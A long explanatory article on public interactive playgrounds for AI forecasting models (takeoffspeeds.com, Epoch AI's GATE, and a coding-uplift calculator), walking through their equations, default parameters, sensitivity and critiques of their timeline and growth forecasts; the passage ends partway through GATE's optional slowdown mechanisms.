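# Interactive parameter playgrounds for AI forecasting models

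## What a parameter playground is, with a three-input example

A parameter playground is a public web page that runs a forecasting model on values the reader chooses. When the reader moves a slider or types a number, the page recalculates and redraws its graphs. Several research groups have published playgrounds for their models of AI progress since 2023, and there are three main ones. The research institute Epoch AI built the first, takeoffspeeds.com, to accompany Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), which was written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI later opened the second for its own model, GATE. The third is the site of the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. All three cover how soon AI will be able to do large parts of human work and, to differing extents, takeoff, the period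 in which AI goes from automating part of human work to far exceeding human ability.

A model here is a set of equations that calculates output numbers from input numbers, called parameters. One parameter might be the doubling time of a trend, and another the amount of computation enough to train an AI that can do any cognitive job. The larger models center on effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its training computation, and its algorithms improve so that they need half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. The equations then convert effective compute into abilities, usually expressed as the share of tasks that AI can do.

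A default is the value a page shows before the reader changes anything, or the result that follows from that value. Some pages also offer presets, which are named sets of parameter values that load together. Presets save a lot of typing when a model has many parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers a simpler model with 8.

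### What kind of forecast comes out

Epoch AI's documentation for the GATE playground warns readers not to treat the playground's predictions as the institute's own. It calls them "conditional forecasts", which depend on both how the designers specified the model and the parameter values. A conditional forecast states what follows if the chosen inputs and equations are right. To judge whether they are right, a forecaster has to look outside the model. An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's final view after making that judgment and adjusting the model's output for what the model leaves out. Davidson published probabilities of this sort in 2023, starting from a model's results and adjusting them because the model excluded certain kinds of sudden jump in AI progress and ignored some of the friction in developing and deploying AI systems.

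Davidson started from the results of a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges and collects the spread of results. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes one with 10,000 draws, available on the same site as the playground. The spread reflects uncertainty only in the inputs that were given a range, not in inputs held at a single value or in the equations.

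### Three kinds of assumption

Some of the assumptions behind a playground's forecast are values the reader can change. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the paper that describes the model, lists among them how strongly AI and human inputs complement each other, the returns to research investment, and the requirements for full automation. The calculation also depends on values that the designers fixed and the page does not show, so a reader who only uses the page will not learn that they exist. Structural assumptions are choices built into the equations, and no input value can change them.

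METR's simpler model, published as a note with code and no sliders, varies some assumptions and fixes others. Its author, Thomas Kwa, gave ranges to five quantities, including how quickly gains in capability turn into automated work, and drew values from those ranges at random. He fixed the path of human labor, which doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. All 40 simulated futures in the model's graph use this path, so the graph doesn't show any uncertainty about it. Kwa also chose, to be conservative, an S-shaped curve for the share of AI research that AI can do. The curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so no setting of the eight parameters produces full automation.

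The AI Futures Model handles the same question with a number. Its curve for the automation of coding has a default ceiling of 105%, which means that AI does all of the coding at some level of capability. METR calls this figure "somewhat arbitrary", but somebody could argue for a different one, whereas in Kwa's model the ceiling is part of the curve's definition. The designer therefore decides whether a belief about AI becomes a parameter or a structural assumption. A reader who disagrees with a slider's value can change it, but has to go to the documentation or the code to dispute a hidden fixed value, and has to write a different model to dispute an equation.

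### From biological anchors to single-purpose apps

The playgrounds descend from Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, now known as the biological anchors report, which came with a computer program but no sliders. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when better algorithms and bigger training runs would meet that requirement. The research nonprofit Ought connected the program to its forecasting platform so that readers could see other people's estimates for various parameters, and Cotra warned that many of the inputs were not well established. In 2023 Davidson kept this core and made two large changes. Progress in hardware and algorithms now depended on spending, and AI could automate part of the research before it could do all of it. *GATE* followed in March 2025 and placed the chain from investment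 to automation inside a model of the whole economy, so that growth pays for more AI. The AI Futures Model site opened in December 2025 and based its estimate of the required effective compute on trends in what AI systems could do, not on the brain. Small apps that each do one calculation appeared in 2026. The framework has lasted better than the numbers first put into it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with foreseeing the present AI boom, but concludes that its headline date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible.

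### The coding-uplift calculator

One of the small apps has only three inputs, few enough to work through by hand. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead presented it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), where they also made coding uplift their preferred anchor for the full AI Futures Model. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so at an uplift of 2 they work twice as fast as they would without AI. The app estimates when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. An AC is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The three inputs are the uplift today (U_now), the uplift that corresponds to AC (U_AC), and a doubling time in months (D).

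What doubles is the uplift minus 1. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the part of the speed that AI adds. The structural assumption is that this added part grows exponentially, with a doubling time that stays the same all the way to AC. The number of doublings still to come is then the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the added part at AC and the added part today, and the wait is that number times D:

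Months to AC = D × log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. On these values the added part is 1 today and has to reach 19. It gets to 2 after five months, 4 after ten, 8 after fifteen and 16 after twenty, and it passes 19 a little over a month later. In the formula, log2(19) is about 4.25, and 4.25 times 5 is about 21 months. Counted from the middle of August 2026, that is May 2028, the date the app gives. (The starting date is a fourth number that the calculation needs, and it is not one of the three parameters.)

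Kokotajlo's median of 2 for the uplift today is a judgment about how to weigh three sources. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey inside the AI company Anthropic, the geometric mean of the answers was 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole.

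The doubling time has a similar history. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 between two Anthropic staff surveys seven months apart, so the part above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened that to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time was above the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling takes longer. The full AI Futures Model gives a median uplift of 32 at AC. The three forecasters expected the true value to be lower because a company can also use AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would, which the model does not count.

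A reasonable person might prefer a different value for each input. The table starts from Kokotajlo's medians and changes one at a time.

| Setting | Uplift today | Doubling time (months) | Uplift at AC | Months to AC | Arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Faster doubling | 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Lower uplift today | 1.2 | 5 | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
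| Higher threshold | 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The biggest shift in the table comes from changing today's uplift. Lowering it from 2 to 1.2 cuts the added part from 1 to 0.2, which takes 2.3 extra doublings to make up. At 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the wait is 44 months. The threshold is in one way the least certain of the three numbers, because nobody had seen an Automated Coder when the forecasters chose it. Yet raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months, because late in exponential growth a single doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

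The doubling time also interacts with the other two inputs. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 always requires about 0.7 of a doubling, which adds 3.5 months to the forecast if the doubling time is 5 months and 7 if it is 10. Cutting the uplift today from 2 to 1.2 adds about 12 months at the shorter doubling time and 23 at the longer. The threshold and the uplift today don't interact with each other, because the logarithm turns their ratio into a difference, so changing one shifts the date by the same number of months whatever the value of the other. A reader can work this out on paper for three inputs, but not for 33. A chart that moves one parameter at a time away from its default shows that parameter's importance only near the defaults, so a reader who has already moved several others can't rely on it.

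People who disagree about AI usually disagree about more than one number. Someone who trusts the Anthropic surveys might enter 4 for the uplift today and 3.5 months for the doubling time, leave the threshold at 20, and get AC in about nine months, in May 2027. Someone who trusts the METR study, and suspects that progress is half as fast as Kokotajlo thinks, might enter 1.2 and 10 months and get AC in about 66 months, in early 2032.

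No setting lets the growth rate change over time. A reader who expects a chip shortage to stall progress in 2028 can lengthen the doubling time, but the longer doubling time then applies from today rather than from 2028. Lifland and colleagues had the opposite mismatch, because they expected uplift to grow somewhat faster than an exponential. Kokotajlo's all-things-considered median for AC in the same post was November 2027, six months earlier than the calculator's answer on Kokotajlo's own inputs. The example illustrates the arithmetic but not the forecasters' current views, which have changed since, as *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explained in November.

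The calculator may have helped the two imaginary readers locate their disagreement. Their forecasts are almost five years apart, and they can now see that none of the gap comes from the threshold, which they share. It comes from how much AI helps engineers today and how fast that help is growing, and researchers can at least try to measure both. But each reader may instead have started with a date in mind, spent a minute or so finding inputs that produced it, and left with the same belief and a graph that matched it.

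Larger models give researchers more room to find where better evidence would be most useful, but they also give readers more room to choose settings that produce a date they already favor. For example, one parameter of the AI Futures Model controls whether the time horizon of AI systems grows faster than exponentially. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In the version that METR examined in early 2026, changing that parameter alone could move the arrival of AC from 2028 to 2049.

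## From settings to a takeoff date: takeoffspeeds.com

The oldest of the three main playgrounds, takeoffspeeds.com, runs Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Its main output is the length of takeoff, and it also gives a date for human-level AI. In the summary of his report on the model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson defines takeoff as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary changes would be profitable and that organizations could make them within a year if they prioritized them. The milestones therefore describe what AI could do, and actual adoption may come much later. Davidson calls AI that can readily do every cognitive task artificial general intelligence (AGI).

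### Distance and speed

The most important input is the AGI training requirement, the amount of computation that would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of the early 2020s. Davidson's best guess is 1e36 FLOP, meaning a 1 followed by 36 zeros of basic arithmetic operations. Cotra's biological anchors report had a median of 1e35 for transformative AI, and Davidson multiplied that by ten because AGI is harder. The largest known training run in mid-2022 used about 3e24. (Davidson's summary refers to the algorithms of 2020 and the site's results page to those of 2022. At the pace of software progress that Davidson assumed, two years make a difference of less than a factor of two.)

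The next setting is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of tasks. The best guess is 1e4, or 10,000, so the 20% threshold is at 1e32. Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the 1e4 figure is weak. Going from 20% of tasks to all of them might take two jumps as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, both early OpenAI language models, which suggests a gap of about 1e5. Extrapolating from the relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about 1e2. Davidson chose a number in between and considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. A reviewer objected, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, that several of these figures are lower bounds, because they ignore how much easier some tasks are for AI than others. The highest of several lower bounds is the one to use, not their average,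 so if the reviewer is right, the gap is wider than 1e4 and takeoff is slower.

How fast AI crosses the gap depends on the growth of effective compute in the largest training run:

E = S × H × D

E is effective compute. S is software, the amount of computation with the old algorithms that one unit is worth with current ones. H is hardware, in FLOP per dollar, and D is the number of dollars spent on computation for the run. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so

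g(E) = g(S) + g(H) + g(D)

takeoff length ≈ gap / g(E)

where g stands for a growth rate. In the second formula the gap is in factors of ten (four of them, on the best guess) and g(E) is in factors of ten per year.

Davidson first worked this out for human investment alone. While companies devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to the largest run, E grows by about 0.7 factors of ten a year, or fivefold. Once that share stops rising, growth slows to about 0.4 factors of ten a year, or two and a half times. If the share has room to rise tenfold, the fast phase lasts about three years and covers two of the four factors of ten. The other two take five more years, for a total of about eight.

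### Returns to research

Software and hardware improve in response to research:

g(S) = r × g(I)

I is all the research input to date, and r is the returns to research. Each time I doubles, S doubles r times. The same equation holds for H, with its own r and I. Doubling the researchers in a given year less than doubles that year's contribution to I, because some duplicate each other's work. A separate parameter sets the size of this reduction.

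For hardware, the full *Takeoff speeds report* calculates r by dividing the growth in FLOP per dollar by the growth in cumulative research spending. For graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, these grew 28% and 5.4% a year, which gives an r of 5.2. For chips in general, r was 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018, so returns have fallen. The model lowers r further as chips approach physical limits.

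The software estimate is much less certain. Davidson assumed that algorithms for training AGI double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields suggested a doubling time of one to two years. Together with a rough estimate of research spending, that assumption gives software returns of 1.25. If research input grows at 25% a year, software grows at 31% and doubles about every 2.2 years.

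Higher spending on hardware research takes years to speed up hardware progress. Davidson expects this annual spending eventually to grow at 17% a year, which would make FLOP per dollar grow at 88%. But I is total spending going back decades, so a few years of higher spending barely change its growth rate, which takes about eight years to pass 10%.

### What automation adds

AI also does some of the research itself. Davidson treats research, like the production of goods, as a large set of tasks that all have to get done. In simplified form,

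Y = (average of w^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output and w is the work that goes into a task. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. With a negative value, even unlimited work on some tasks can't fully compensate for a shortage on the rest.

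Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. People move to the remaining ones, each of which now gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work as before. If AI puts the same amount of work into each of its own tasks, output rises by that factor. If AI does an unlimited amount, w^ρ for its tasks goes to zero, only the human tasks contribute to the average, and output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

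With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is 3, so automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64. The upper figure would grow without limit as x approached 1, so Davidson added tasks that only equipment can do. In software research, the equipment is the computing power for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would multiply the world's output by about 6 and progress in hardware research by about 100.

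The program puts these pieces together by repeating the same steps for each interval of simulated time:

1. Multiply S, H and D to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Find the share of tasks that AI can do at that level, and check whether there is enough computing power to run it on all of them.
3. Divide labor, equipment and computing power among software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy, and calculate what each produces.
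4. Increase S and H according to the research done, and D according to economic growth and the share of the economy that goes into training.

Davidson built rules for investment into the model. When AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, investors and governments "wake up" to its potential. After that, global spending on computation grows at 22% a year, human input to software research at 25% instead of 20%, and annual input to hardware research at 17% instead of 4%. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run also rises quickly until it reaches a cap.

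Davidson's successive estimates show how much each addition matters.

| Calculation | Takeoff length |
| --- | --- |
| Simple division, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model with automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of the Monte Carlo simulation | 3 years |

With human investment alone, the full model gives a slower takeoff than the simple division does, because it includes delays such as the one in hardware research. Automation then makes takeoff about two and a half times as fast and also brings AGI forward. On the best-guess inputs, AI could readily automate all cognitive work in 2044, compared with 2050 for transformative AI in Cotra's framework. Help from AI before AGI moves the date about six years earlier and faster growth in training budgets moves it about two years earlier, while other changes in the model move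 it later.

### What is on the site

The playground has a form for entering parameters, graphs of the main variables, summary tables of the results, and Davidson's justifications for the defaults. On the graphs, the software line turns almost vertical as AGI approaches. Davidson expects less than a year between AGI and AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, because AGIs would multiply the labor in software research more than tenfold.

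A separate page, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, explains the mathematics behind a clickable diagram. The model has one production function each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. All three take capital (K), labor (L), effective compute (C), the level of automation (A) and total factor productivity (TFP), which is how efficiently the economy uses its other inputs. Labor and TFP change independently of the three functions' output, which determines capital, effective compute and the level of automation in the next interval.

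The site also has four reports whose results don't depend on the reader's inputs. Epoch AI considers the Monte Carlo report especially important because it summarizes the developments most plausible under the model. Each of the 10,000 runs draws its parameters from the range between Davidson's conservative and aggressive values. Some parameters are correlated, so a high training requirement usually comes with a wide gap. If a combination implies that AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, the program keeps the training requirement and redraws the other parameters. *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a median of 2043 for full automation and an 89% probability that it happens before 2100. The middle 80% of takeoffs last between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson's all-things-considered forecast has almost the same median takeoff length, 3 years, but a range of 0.3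 to 20 years, so the simulated spread understates Davidson's own uncertainty.

A second Monte Carlo report uses more aggressive training requirements, with a median of about 1e31. The third report, which Epoch AI calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis", ranks the parameters by importance. It moves one parameter at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value, keeps the others at their best guesses, and compares the takeoff lengths. The training requirement matters most, followed by the gap, the penalty for duplicated research and software returns. This ranking holds only near the defaults, so the reviewer asked for each parameter's effect to be averaged over different values of the others, which formal methods such as Sobol indices can do.

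The last report compares scenarios side by side. The code repository, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, lists nine scenarios, which combine conservative, best-guess and aggressive parameters with short, middling and long timelines. Of the four reports, this one is the most useful for a reader who disagrees with Davidson on several points at once, because it changes groups of inputs together.

### Lowering the training requirement

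A reader who thinks AGI needs much less computation than Davidson assumes might lower the requirement from 1e36 to 1e33. The gap is a ratio, so if the reader leaves it at 1e4, the threshold for automating 20% of tasks also falls, from 1e32 to 1e29, and so does the wake-up threshold. Training runs then have to grow a thousand times less to reach each milestone, so every date moves earlier.

Takeoff also gets shorter, even though the distance is the same. Davidson estimated that a billion-dollar training run in 2030 would reach about 2e29, so AI would reach the new 20% threshold around then or slightly earlier. The largest run would still be using a small share of the world's chips, and companies could increase that share by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Davidson expected that factor to be only 10 to 100 after 2030. In the simple calculation above, if the share can rise a hundredfold instead of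 tenfold, effective compute grows at the faster rate throughout takeoff, which then takes about six years instead of eight, though automation shortens both figures.

However, Davidson would probably change the gap too. If AGI is easier to train, there is less room between present AI and AGI for a wide gap. Davidson's own comparison pairs a requirement of 1e33 with a gap of 1e3, which gives full automation in 2038, and a requirement of 1e39 with a gap of 1e6, which gives 2050.

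Narrowing the gap shortens takeoff, but it also delays AGI. With a requirement of 1e33, a gap of 1e3 puts the 20% threshold at 1e30 instead of 1e29, so AI starts to help with research later. A reader who moved only the one slider would therefore see a date somewhat earlier than 2038, but would be using a combination of inputs that Davidson considers less likely. The effect is so counterintuitive that the reviewer recommended a reminder wherever it might come up.

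In the two Monte Carlo reports, which include all the other uncertainties, lowering the median requirement from 1e36 to 1e31 moves the median date from 2043 to 2034 and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. Kokotajlo, who had already written a story of the 2020s, set the requirement even lower to try to make the model match it.

### Defaults from 2023

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the group's own playground, gives the Full Takeoff Model's original date for AGI as 2040, while Davidson's summary gives 2044. One setting might explain the difference. It allows for the possibility that an AI too small to count as AGI may match one if it gets more time to think, and Davidson found that including this makes the best-guess date about five years earlier. The setting was off in the version the reviewer saw. The reviewer wanted it on because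 the results were very sensitive to it and AI developers were almost certain to use this trade-off between size and thinking time.

Both dates are now outdated. Computation and algorithms have advanced faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that with newer data, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The project's post doesn't list the revised settings, so readers can't check the figure from the post alone, but an earlier date is plausible. Davidson described the slow software progress in the defaults as conservative, and estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI two to five years closer. That isn't enough to move the date from 2040 to 2030, so the growth of computation or some other input must account for the rest.

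A reader who opened the playground today and trusted the defaults would thus be wrong about the date by roughly a decade. They would also get an odd picture of current AI investment. The surge in investment that the model calls "waking up" is already under way, but its median year in the Monte Carlo report is 2036, and Davidson's central guess for the most expensive training run of 2030 was about $4 billion.

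The simulated distributions also include outdated runs, which make their dates earlier. In the report with aggressive training requirements, 10% of the runs reach full automation by the beginning of 2027. By December 2026 a reader can rule out nearly all of those runs, but the percentiles still include them. Removing them would move the percentile dates later, but by much less than the new data moves them earlier.

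It is harder to tell whether the default takeoff of about five years is now too long or too short. Faster software progress shortens takeoff. But Davidson also noted that the surest way to avoid a very sudden takeoff is to scale up training runs before AI becomes highly capable, since that leaves less room for a rapid scale-up later. Companies have been doing this. Updating the forecast means changing the growth rates and starting values, which date from 2022, as well as the two best-known inputs, the training requirement and the gap.

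There is little sign that Epoch AI has done this updating on the site. When it launched the playground in 2023, it said it was actively developing the model. The code repository contains 692 saved changes but no official release, and still carries a notice that the code is a work in progress and needs cleaning up. On a development copy of the site, the Monte Carlo results are identical to those in Davidson's summary of June 2023. The description page on the same copy gives different medians, 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for takeoff, so the two pages appear to come from different versions of the model. This evidence doesn't show when the live playground was last revised, but the safest assumption is that its defaults are the original ones.

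Changing the settings wouldn't be enough to fix the investment rules. Davidson listed them among the model's limitations and called them "hacky" because they don't represent the incentives of the companies that pay for research and training. A reader can make the world wake up sooner by lowering the 6% threshold, but spending then rises at the entered rates whether or not AI would earn the money back.

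## When the page must solve an optimization problem: Epoch AI's GATE playground

GATE calculates how fast spending on AI will rise, whereas in the Full Takeoff Model Davidson chose the rates and readers can enter their own. The program searches for the division of the world's output between AI, other investment and consumption that would leave people best off over the long run, then bases its growth forecast on that plan. GATE therefore doesn't need a rule for when investors "wake up". But real investors may behave nothing like the plan, and the program sometimes fails to find the right one.

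The model has three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into economic output. Some of the output then pays for more AI, and the loop starts again.

### From investment to automated tasks

Money for AI goes into chips, research on better chips and research on better algorithms. Chips wear out at 30% a year, and the faster companies try to expand the stock, the more each additional chip costs. Better designs improve only the chips that companies buy afterwards, whereas better algorithms improve every chip already installed. For software, progress follows this equation:

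g = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is the efficiency of the algorithms, g is its yearly growth rate, and I is yearly spending on software research (Davidson's equation used all research to date instead). λ (lambda) determines how much a bigger budget speeds up progress, and φ (phi) determines how much harder new ideas become to find as S rises. θ (theta) is a constant set to match today's growth. Hardware has an equation of the same form. The ratio λ/φ corresponds to Davidson's returns to research, and Epoch AI uses the same default values as Davidson. Software and hardware progress both slow as they approach a ceiling, which for software is a 10,000-fold improvement on 2025.

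The automation rule in *GATE* has three parts:

f = f0, if C is at most T / 10^G

f = f0 + (1 − f0) × (log C − log T + G) / G, if C is between T / 10^G and T

f = 1, if C is above T

f is the share of tasks AI can do, and f0 is the share at the start, 10% by default. C is the effective compute behind the most capable AI. T is the effective compute needed to automate all tasks, including physical work, and defaults to 1e36.5. G is the gap, in factors of ten. Logarithms are base 10. So f stays at f0 until C reaches a threshold, and after that each tenfold increase in C automates the same additional share of tasks.

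The reader sets the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025, about 5e25, and T, rather than setting G directly. That distance is 10.8 factors of ten, so the default fraction of 55% makes G about 5.9. Automation begins to rise at roughly 4e30, and each further factor of ten automates about another 15% of all tasks. Because the gap is defined this way, lowering the training requirement also narrows the gap, which doesn't happen on takeoffspeeds.com.

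C is larger than the training run because an AI can do harder tasks if it gets more computation while it is running. On the default settings, this extra computation is equivalent to up to 300 times more training. A training run of about 1e28, only about 230 times the starting value, is therefore enough to reach the threshold.

In GATE, computation that doesn't go into training goes into running "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the computation assigned to it divided by the computation needed to match one person. Matching one person takes from 1e15 FLOP a year on the easiest task to 1e24 on the hardest. The world's starting stock of 1e28 FLOP a year could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, or 10,000 on the hardest if AI were already able to do it.

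### From automated tasks to output

The third module combines people, digital workers and capital:

Y = A × X^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

X = (average of (L + N)^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y is the world's yearly output. X is the combined labor of people and AI, where L is the number of people on a task and N the number of digital workers, which is zero if AI can't do the task yet. K is capital other than computers, such as buildings and machines. F stands for things that nobody can make more of, such as land. The exponents α (alpha) and μ (mu) determine how much capital and land contribute. Their defaults are 0.35 and 0, so land drops out unless the reader brings it in. A is productivity, which GATE holds constant. The model therefore leaves out all technical progress except in AI hardware and software, and Epoch AI expects that including the rest would make growth faster. (The paper uses the letter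 T for both X and the training requirement.)

As in Davidson's model, the more negative ρ is, the more the tasks that AI can't do hold back everything else. The page accepts values from −5 to −0.2, with a default of −0.65. Economists usually state this as an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is about 0.61 at the default. The designers based the default on published elasticities for the economy as a whole, which range from 0.45 to 0.87, rather than on measurements of particular pairs of tasks. They converted both ends of that range to ρ and chose a value near the middle.

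How much automation raises output depends heavily on ρ. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks, with unlimited digital workers, while capital stays the same. By Davidson's formula, combined labor then rises by a factor of 2^(1−1/ρ) if people move to the remaining tasks, and by half that factor if they can't. Output rises by either factor raised to the power 0.65, the default weight of labor.

| ρ | Output if people change tasks | Output if they can't |
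| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 15 times | 9.5 times |
| −0.65 (default) | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| −5 | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |

### Searching for the plan

What remains is to decide how much of Y to invest and in what. GATE gives the decision to a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker common in economic models, who wants to make this sum as large as possible:

V = sum over all years of e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

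Here c is consumption per person in year t, β (beta) is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year, and n is population growth. η (eta) determines how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner has perfect foresight and keeps all the gains from AI. The economist Ben Golub pointed out in a review published by Epoch AI that a market with sufficiently complete contracts would produce the same plan, apart from research spillovers.

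GATE has to search for the best plan, whereas the coding-uplift calculator gets its date from a formula. For each year, the program divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computation between training and running AI. Since each set of shares adds up to 100%, that leaves five numbers to choose per year. The plan covers 80 years, but the program works out 160 so that the end of the calculation doesn't distort the plan, which brings the total to 800 numbers. The program uses gradient descent, which starts from a guess at all of them, calculates V, makes small changes that increase it, and repeats until the changes barely increase V or it reaches its limit on rounds.

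The search may settle on a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would be better. It may also stall where V is almost flat. The graphs then show the consequences of a bad plan, but may look no different from correct ones. *GATE* lists three parameters that need particular care. Values of ρ close to zero or far below it can make the calculation unstable, as can values of η that are very large or almost exactly 1, and too small a gap can make automation jump. Combinations of other settings can also cause problems. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) counts over forty parameters and describes the solver as "some clunky variant of gradient descent".

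Epoch AI warned users of the playground about such errors and suggested checking unintuitive results by changing the settings slightly to see whether the results change a lot. If moving ρ from −0.65 to −0.66 halved the growth rate in some year, the cause would more likely be the solver than the economics. But a stable result can still be wrong, because two searches with nearly identical settings may well end at the same bad plan. The later version of the documentation keeps the warning but omits the suggested check.

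The program also runs two checks of its own. In one, it solves the problem again using a much cruder plan, with one set of choices for each phase of automation. If the crude plan achieves a higher V than the full one, the full search has failed. The other check changes the formula for valuing very high consumption, where the original is nearly flat, and looks for a better plan. The page usually displays an error warning when the search doesn't converge. These precautions are sensible, but the published paper still contains a drafting note to explain how the solver avoids getting stuck, and no explanation follows. Golub wanted the main text to explain the solution method, which is in an appendix, and found the playground's curves too jagged.

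### Growth of 23% in 2027

On the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), an article by two of the model's developers, calls this figure "extremely unlikely" to be correct. In the article's default run, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of tasks.

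The planned investment explains much of this. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is 24% of world output and more than a hundred times the designers' estimate of what companies spent on computing in 2024. People earn about $50 trillion a year for their work, and the planner is certain that AI will eventually be able to do all of it, so reaching that point sooner is worth an enormous amount. Nothing ties the plan's first year to actual company spending. Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* described the initial investment as unrealistic and advised against reading the results as precise quantitative predictions.

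Lowering ρ, which a reader might try first, makes the tasks AI can't do a stronger bottleneck. Economists who doubt explosive growth often argue that such bottlenecks will hold it back, but Potlogea and Ho found that even much stronger ones usually still allow a large acceleration. The formula behind the table suggests why. With ρ at −5, automating half of all tasks raises output by at most 1.7 times, but automating 90% raises it by up to six times, and on the default settings AI eventually does everything. A low ρ therefore delays most of the growth until late in automation but doesn't prevent it.

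In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) gave the 23% figure odds of around one in a thousand. The episode's notes list it among the paper's "bold claims". They also tried the playground, where Seth Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the page would accept and still got 10% growth in 2030. He objected that a model should allow for the possibility of no takeoff, even if its designers think takeoff is more likely. This is a fair complaint about the slider ranges, because someone who expects ordinary growth learns little about which belief separates them from Epoch AI if every available value produces a boom.

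Andrey Fradkin changed the gap fraction from 55% to 40%, which delayed full automation somewhat and moved the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. With the default training requirement, the smaller fraction raises the threshold by a factor of about 40, so automation starts later and then proceeds faster. Fradkin found it suspicious that a parameter whose value nobody knows had so much influence. Epoch AI also considers the gap influential, and lists it with the training requirement and the returns to research as the settings that probably matter most.

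### Three switches that slow growth

The designers thought the default results were far too aggressive and looked for what might be missing. They added three mechanisms, all off unless the reader turns them on.

The first switch is for research spillovers. A company that pays for research gets only part of the benefit because others learn from it, so companies do less research than would be best for everyone. With this switch on, the planner underestimates the value of research by a factor of 2 to 20, which the reader chooses. According to the paper's appendix, the planner makes one plan using this underestimate, and the program then calculates the outcome using the true returns. Epoch AI's documentation, however, describes the switch as also lowering the true returns, which would slow growth more.

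The second makes investors uncertain about how much AI can automate. The reader enters several possible ceilings and a probability for each. In the documentation's example, investors initially give a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80%, and a 20% chance that there is no limit. Once AI passes the halfway point, they drop the first possibility. The documentation then splits its 50% evenly between the other two, which gives 55% and 45%, but the formula in the paper preserves their ratio, which gives 60% and 40%. The program takes the highest ceiling on the list as the true one, so investors' doubts always turn out to be unfounded. A reader who thinks AI will never be able to do some tasks has to leave full automation off the list. Even then, Epoch AI generally finds similar growth up to the ceiling, provided the ceiling is high enough.

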